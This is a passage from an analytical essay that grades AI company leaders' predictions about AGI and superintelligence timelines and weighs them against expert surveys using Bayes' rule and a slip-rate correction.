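Press reports have again made the claim more definite. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei believes AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, but links to an article with "shortly after 2027" in its title.

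None of these dates has passed, although "late 2026" has only four weeks left. The evidence so far on Amodei's own examples is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly review *AI #196* credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the machine-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same issue describes AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing, so an extremely good novel, another of Amodei's examples, may take longer.

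The deadline for his 2023 forecast has passed. He predicted a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour's conversation, and by August 2026 models plainly had enough knowledge for that. The table includes the word "mostly" because a model can do well for an hour and still lack abilities that a person needs at work. In August 2025, two years after the forecast, GPT-5 scored a little under 60% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues based on a well-educated adult.

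In 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years is most or all of the period covered by a two- or three-year forecast. He also said he might not have predicted how far AI would get in coding.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models might reach AI safety level 3 in 2025. The company uses this label for models that could help an unskilled person do work towards chemical or biological weapons that now requires something like a PhD in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections for that level. It did so as a precaution, saying it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it was uncertain whether the model had the predicted ability.

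Amodei's most recent forecast with a deadline is from a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The deadline is therefore November 2036, but "relics of the past" could mean either that cures exist or that hardly anyone still falls ill. If clinical trials take six years, as in the earlier example, the last of the new drugs would have to enter trials by late 2030.

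In 2007, Amodei told a friend that the Singularity, the moment when AI overtakes the human brain, would come by 2040, according to a New York Times story relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. A private remark reported third-hand is no basis for a grade, but it suggests that his predicted dates have moved earlier by a decade or more since he was a student.

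### Altman on agents and superintelligence

Altman hedges more than Amodei. In January 2025 he said the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, so it would be unfair to score this as a flat prediction. Coding agents did come into real use in 2025, and Anthropic's output per engineer began to climb that year. But Michigan Public found in October that many software engineers, though not all, saw little lasting benefit. One said AI was great for small tools that "you'll use once and then throw away". Altman himself said this December that at the start of 2026 people used models for some coding, but building entire applications with them wasn't yet mainstream (ETV Bharat, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026).

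He said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" be developed during the current presidential term, which ends on 20 January 2029. Some people also treat a November 2024 interview as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2025, because he answered "AGI" when asked what he was excited about in 2025. That answer is too ambiguous to grade, since one can be excited in 2025 about something that arrives later.

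Sam Altman's predicted dates for superintelligence have moved earlier. In September 2024 he thought it possible "in a few thousand days", which means between 2030 and 2038 if "a few" is two to five. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that in "another couple of years" AI would plausibly make scientific discoveries that people can't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. He also said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that do things people can't.

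A grader who finds these quotes in the Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez could easily misdate them. The page is dated 21 June 2026, but a version of the story first appeared on 26 September 2025, a fact given only in a note at the end. Counting "another couple of years" from the later date would give Altman's prediction about nine extra months to come true.

If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, AI has contributed to a major discovery ten months before his two years are up. No one can prove that people couldn't have made it "on their own", and Alpöge was guiding the model. His June 2025 forecast, that systems capable of "novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, is less demanding and has come true on any ordinary reading. If "likely" means 70%, the forecast scores 0.09, while the 10% baseline scores 0.81. One such success more than offsets the loss on a prediction like Amodei's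 about code.

In September 2026 Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, so by his own account he had been too cautious. This is a little hard to reconcile with the *Die Welt* interview, in which he said something "we could properly call superintelligence" was about two years away. He may have used a less demanding standard in 2025 than in 2026, but he gave no definition that would settle the question.

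On 1 December Altman predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that by the end of the year people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed". The speed-up can be graded if someone picks a measure now, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the change in expectations can't be. He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Language models passed people on perplexity in about 2022, so by OpenAI's own measure the claim has been true for years.

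Some of these forecasts now depend on the companies' decisions as well as on technology. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. It had already paused training of its most capable models in September, the same month Amodei called for a slower pace. If AGI arrives late because the companies held it back, a forecast that made no exception for a deliberate delay has still missed. The reason for the delay belongs in the notes next to the verdict, because it affects what the miss implies about the forecaster's understanding of the technology.

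### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI might "totally fail". In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal, by its own measurements.

OpenAI sets the date, builds the system, chooses the measurements and announces the result. It could declare such a goal met without being dishonest, because "intern" is a vague term. An intern's work can range from fixing a small bug to helping write a paper, and a company that wants to meet a deadline can choose whichever meaning fits what it has built.

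OpenAI described its intern as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own data, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October. Extending the curve fitted earlier to those data suggests that they would complete about 17% of tasks that take three working days, though this is only a rough guide because the longest tasks in the data are much shorter. A system that finishes about one in six such tasks alone, and others with help, meets the weakest reasonable definition of an intern, but the strictest would require it to finish most of them alone. The goal is therefore undecided under the rule for undefined terms.

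Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine the related question of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It found the roughly twofold speed-up described earlier and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR also warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, or might look larger than it was because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

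The verdict was not fully independent because Anthropic made redactions, but METR had the right to disclose them and to state whether its conclusions depended on them. OpenAI could make its 2028 goal far more informative by publishing a definition of "true automated AI researcher" now and having a group like METR apply it.

### Hassabis's changing range

Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew around 1900 and seeing whether it discovers relativity.

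| Said | AGI in | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "a few years, maybe within a decade" | By 2033 |
| Autumn 2024 | Perhaps ten years | About 2034 |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years" | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| July 2025 | 50% chance by 2030 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | 2030 |

In the two months from January to March 2025, the middle of his range moved by almost four years, a slip rate of about 22. He probably learned nothing in those weeks that justified such a change. He was giving rough ranges in conversation, and in March he spoke of the abilities that would start "moving towards" AGI. His date hasn't moved since he began stating a probability.

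Hassabis's 50% forecast for AGI by 2030 is honest if he is that unsure, but it can't score very well. It will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then, which will beat the 10% baseline if it does and lose to it if it doesn't.

His forecast about medicine was easier to test, because it concerned something much better defined than AGI. In January 2025 he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, and said "that's the plan". Other companies already had such drugs in trials, so he must have meant those of Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs. A year later he gave the end of 2026 as the new date, so the forecast had moved by one year in one year, a slip rate of 1.

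### Zuckerberg's engineers

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. The coding agents of late 2025 came close if the job is only to write code as instructed, but a mid-level engineer also interprets vague requests, keeps a project going for weeks and answers for the result. Cherny, whose company sells one of the best-known coding agents, said in October 2025 that AI wrote most code but that engineers were still necessary.

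In April 2025 Zuckerberg made a more measurable forecast, that within a year AI would do perhaps half of the development on Meta's AI models. Grading it requires Meta's internal figures and a decision about what to count, which was also disputed for Amodei's 90% forecast.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Redwood Research wanted a similarly plain admission from Amodei. Such an admission makes a prediction easier to grade, because the forecaster no longer disputes that it was wrong.

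Two months later Altman said that the path to superintelligence was shorter than he had thought. His remark is compatible with Zuckerberg's, which was about agents that do people's everyday work, where instructions are vague and nobody can check the result automatically. The most surprising advances of 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check every step.

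## How much weight should a past record and a speaker's interests carry?

Most people who look up an executive's record want to know how seriously to take the next prediction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely the speaker was to say the same thing in either case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the event is near ÷ chance of the statement if it isn't)

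Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An executive then says that AGI is two years away.

- If the executive would say this 90% of the time when AGI is near and 75% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.2. The odds rise to 0.3 and the probability to 23%.
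- If the executive would say it 80% of the time when AGI is near and only 20% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 4. The odds rise to 1 and the probability to 50%.

A speaker who says "two years" every year has a ratio of 1, so the listener should stay at 20%. This is true even if AGI arrives two years after one of these statements, because the speaker would have said "two years" anyway.

Such speakers are more informative when they depart from their usual prediction. At the 90% and 75% rates above, the executive makes no prediction 10% of the time when AGI is near and 25% of the time when it isn't. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the listener's probability that AGI is near from 20% to 9%, a bigger change than the prediction makes. Zuckerberg's remark in July that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected is informative for the same reason. Similarly,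 a sceptic who doubts every date adds little information by doubting the next one.

If five executives each have a ratio of 1.2 and all predict AGI within two years, multiplying the ratios gives about 2.5, which raises the 20% to 38%. But multiplying is valid only if they reached their views independently. If all five are extrapolating the same chart, their predictions count as one piece of evidence, and the listener should stay near 23%.

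### Correcting a date that slips

For a speaker who keeps postponing, one can also correct the date itself. Let h be the time from the statement to the predicted date, and s the slip rate (how far the date moves per year that passes). After a time t, the date has moved later by s × t, so the time still to wait is

h + st − t = h − (1 − s)t

The event arrives when this reaches zero:

t = h ÷ (1 − s)

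At a slip rate of 0.5, the wait is therefore twice as long as predicted, and at 0.9 it is ten times as long.

Musk wrote on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, then 16 months away. The table adjusts that date using slip rates from Musk's and Amodei's earlier records, plus one invented rate.

| Slip rate | Taken from | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
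| 0 | Musk's date at face value | End of 2027 |
| 0.3 | Amodei on powerful AI | 2028 |
| 0.56 | Musk on AI smarter than any one human | 2029 |
| 0.8 | Musk on self-driving | 2033 |
| 0.83 | Musk's predictions of April 2024 and August 2026, if they describe the same event | 2034 |
| 0.9 | Invented | End of 2039 |
| 1 or more | Musk on AI ahead of all humanity | Never |

The corrected date becomes more sensitive to the slip rate as the rate approaches 1. Adding 0.01 to the rate makes the corrected date about four months later when the rate is around 0.8, and about 16 months later when it is around 0.9. Musk's record isn't precise enough to settle differences that small. The 0.83 comes from two statements, and Marcus quotes the earlier one as "probably around the end of next year". If "around" allows three months either way, the slip rate is anywhere from 0.73 to 0.94, and the corrected date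 is anywhere from 2031 to 2048.

Self-driving offers one test of the method. Musk said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was two years away. A listener who calculated his slip rate in March 2018, after one postponement, would have got 0.89 and a corrected date of late 2033. The same calculation in July 2023 would have given mid-2025. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, so the 2023 estimate looks very accurate if a limited service in one city counts as complete autonomy, but it was too early if the term means driving anywhere.

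The formula also fails for honest forecasters whose date keeps moving later because they give a breakthrough the same chance every year. Their slip rate is about 1, so the formula implies that the breakthrough will never happen. It fails for Son too, whose date for superintelligence has moved earlier by two years per year. It turns his "two years" into eight months and implausibly puts superintelligence in early 2027.

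Musk's record on self-driving cars may not apply to language models. A company can't remove the driver until the car is right almost every time, on every kind of road, but it can sell a chatbot that makes mistakes. Musk's self-driving dates may have slipped because the last rare errors were so hard to remove or because he is an optimist, and his record doesn't show which. If the rare errors were the reason, 0.8 is too pessimistic for AI in general, though perhaps not for "anything digital", which includes work where errors have serious consequences. If the reason was his optimism, the rate should carry over.

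Todd (2026) offers a milder correction in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This multiplies their timelines by one to three, a slip rate between 0 and 0.67, and would put Musk's event between the end of 2027 and August 2030. But the rule is for AI company leaders as a group, and Todd derived it from a period of unusually fast progress, so it may correct too little for the least accurate leaders.

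### Money

Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an ‘Insult,’ Delays Retiring* reported in June 2026 that SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI. Son also wants SoftBank to be worth ¥200 trillion by 2040, more than five times its value at the time. Investors who think superintelligence is two years away will pay more for shares in both companies. Musk has similar interests, because Tesla develops humanoid robots. He forecasts that the world will have about a billion of them by 2036, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*.

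Such forecasts can help sell products as well as shares. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) discusses what Musk's July forecast means for small British firms deciding whether to adopt AI now.

Marcus says Musk's projections "invariably" miss in the direction that drives up his stock. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", and that even their warnings about danger serve to make customers depend on them.

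A pattern of errors can't establish the motive, however. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, whom Barfield also quotes, points out that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at an AI company. They would make the same predictions without owning any shares. But if AI companies attract mainly optimists, their leaders would agree that AGI is near whether or not it is, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

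Under Bayes' rule, a speaker's interest in making a prediction weakens it as evidence by pulling the likelihood ratio towards 1. It doesn't turn the prediction into evidence for the opposite, as people sometimes assume when they dismiss a forecast as marketing. Suppose an executive knows exactly when AGI will arrive and always announces it when it is near. If money tempts the executive to make the same announcement half the time when AGI isn't near, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, and a listener who started at 20% moves to 33%. If the executive makes the false announcement five times in six, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the listener moves only to 23%, despite the executive's perfect knowledge.

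Investment is also evidence that a speaker is sincere. Son would hardly have committed $65 billion to OpenAI if he privately expected AI to stall. But a sincere prediction can still be wrong, and now that the money is committed, he has another reason to keep saying the same thing.

Critics and independent forecasters have interests too, though usually much smaller ones. Marcus and Naam publish newsletters that seek subscribers, and both would lose some standing if they had to admit that the executives were right. The AI Futures Project is famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, which gives it an interest in early dates, but its forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved this to mid-2028. (The milestone is the point at which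 an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) Honest forecasters should be expected to revise in both directions, because a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now.

### Inside knowledge

Executives see models months before the public does, know what the next training run will cost, and decide what the company works on. This knowledge should be most useful for predicting the coming year. It is much less useful for predictions about 2035, because even their own companies haven't built the models that will exist then.

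Outsiders can seldom check what insiders know, but METR tried to in its November report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the evidence the company redacted was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. One sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence. Critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. Anthropic is giving six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, which should give them better information without making them more independent.

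The sceptical case also depends on what companies disclose. Naam says his critique uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. If Anthropic's agents do much better on real work than OpenAI's, his conclusion could be wrong for Anthropic and he couldn't tell. Companies can also choose to publish flattering numbers, though OpenAI's figures on real tasks weren't especially flattering.

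### What the law expects of a forecast

American law treats forecasts more leniently than statements of fact. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a listed company's forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This "safe harbour" doesn't cover initial public offerings, companies that don't yet report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or cases brought by the SEC.

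Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", statements so vague or plainly promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Tesla defeated its investors' 2024 lawsuit over Musk's self-driving predictions on this ground, and the judge didn't have to find that the predictions were sound. A listener might likewise treat such predictions as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

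Customers have got further than investors in suing Tesla. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let owners who had paid for Full Self-Driving sue as a class, though the ruling did not decide who is right. A central issue is Tesla's old claim that its cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. That claim was about the cars as they were at the time, though it sounds like a forecast.

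Regulators have also concentrated on claims about what companies currently sell or do. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had misled buyers with the name "Autopilot", and threatened to suspend its sales licence for 30 days. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla changed its marketing. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't.

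The claim "our model does this today" deserves more weight than "our model will do this in two years". A false claim about the present can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, while a wrong date rarely has legal consequences, especially when the prediction comes with warnings. Standard warnings written by lawyers don't show how uncertain the speaker is.

### Other people's dates

The latest large panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's, from April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is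 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

Headlines that say "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the "if". Multiplying by the 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. (This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two different questions.)

Researchers' answers depend heavily on wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian, summarises an AI Impacts survey taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation will be automated by 2098. Only 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where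 AI Impacts drew its sample.

The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates outside the companies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, before METR's report changed their minds, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 not far below 50%.

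| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2026 | AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Son, June 2026 | AI 10,000 times smarter than a human | 2028 |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI, not defined | "Probably" by January 2029 |
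| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all of people's cognitive abilities | 50% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes a long Turing test and several exams, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
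| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with a forecast date of August 2028. The forecasts for the two questions are four years apart, even though they come from much the same kind of forecasters.

Some of the gap between executives and experts comes from these differences in definition. A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before AI outperforms top professionals in every office job at an acceptable price. But definitions don't explain the whole gap. Hassabis's definition is as strict as the institute's in most respects, and he gives AI a 50% chance of meeting it by 2030, while the panel's median implies less than 20%.

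Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also misstated the gap when it wrote that an earlier round of the panel gave the executives' timeline only a 23% chance. The Effective Altruism Forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* points out that the panelists were estimating what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

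Researchers' dates have moved too. The survey's 50% date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) collected the 2023 answers from 2,778 researchers. The date moved 19 years earlier in eight years, a slip rate of −2.4. The correction used for Musk shortens the researchers' 18-year wait to 18 ÷ 3.4, or about five years, which moves their date to early 2030. That is earlier than 2034, one of Musk's corrected dates. The result deserves no more trust than Son's eight months, since 12 of the 19 years came between two surveys a year apart. But anyone who moves Musk's date later because of his record should be equally willing to move the researchers' date earlier.

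80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates and none seems especially reliable.

### When both sides have been wrong

Executives' predictions have often been too early, and experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks. Each side cites the other's errors as support for its own view, but both can be wrong, as they would be if Musk predicted 2027, the experts predicted 2050 and AGI arrived in 2033.

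A missed deadline favours the slower view, but by a limited amount. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a 50% chance by the end of 2027 while the other gives it 5%. If the event doesn't happen by then, the forecasters had given that outcome 50% and 95%, so the faster forecaster's share of the listener's trust falls from 50% to 34%. If the event does happen, the ratio is 50 to 5, and the slower forecaster's share falls to 9%.

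The two sides also made errors about different things. Todd finds that most forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, but were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. These findings are compatible with Naam's claim that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Neither result shows when an AI system will be able to do every office job.

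Mowshowitz goes further and writes that only what happens next matters, not past predictive failures. That is right when there is direct evidence about the technology. A listener who could read METR's full report wouldn't need Amodei's record. But the key parts of the report are redacted, so his record still helps a little in deciding how much to trust his summary.

### Weighing one forecast

Amodei said in June 2026 that powerful AI, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, was likely if AI kept scaling for another year or two, that is, by June 2028 at the latest. How likely is it that such a system will exist by then?

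The starting estimate should come from people other than Amodei. The institute's experts gave their version of AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, which is about 3% by June 2028 if the chance is spread evenly over the years. Metaculus's date of October 2032 implies about 19% by June 2028 if the chance is the same every year. Neither group was forecasting exactly what Amodei calls powerful AI, so a round figure of 10% is precise enough.

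Amodei has inside knowledge and his dates have slipped only moderately, but he also has a company to finance and has been giving dates in this range since 2024. Suppose he would make his statement 90% of the time if powerful AI were that close and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability from 10% to 14%. The increase should arguably be smaller, because the forecasters on Metaculus had already heard him.

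METR's finding that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before came after both sets of forecasts. Lifland and colleagues note that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If such a finding is twice as likely in a world where powerful AI arrives by June 2028 as in one where it doesn't, the 14% probability rises to 25%. Someone who distrusts the redacted evidence might use a ratio of 1.3, which gives 18%. A ratio of 4 gives 40%.

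Every number in this calculation except the dates is open to dispute, but some affect the result more than others. Ignoring Amodei's statement lowers the result from 25% to 18%. Starting from 20% instead of 10% raises it from 25% to 43%.
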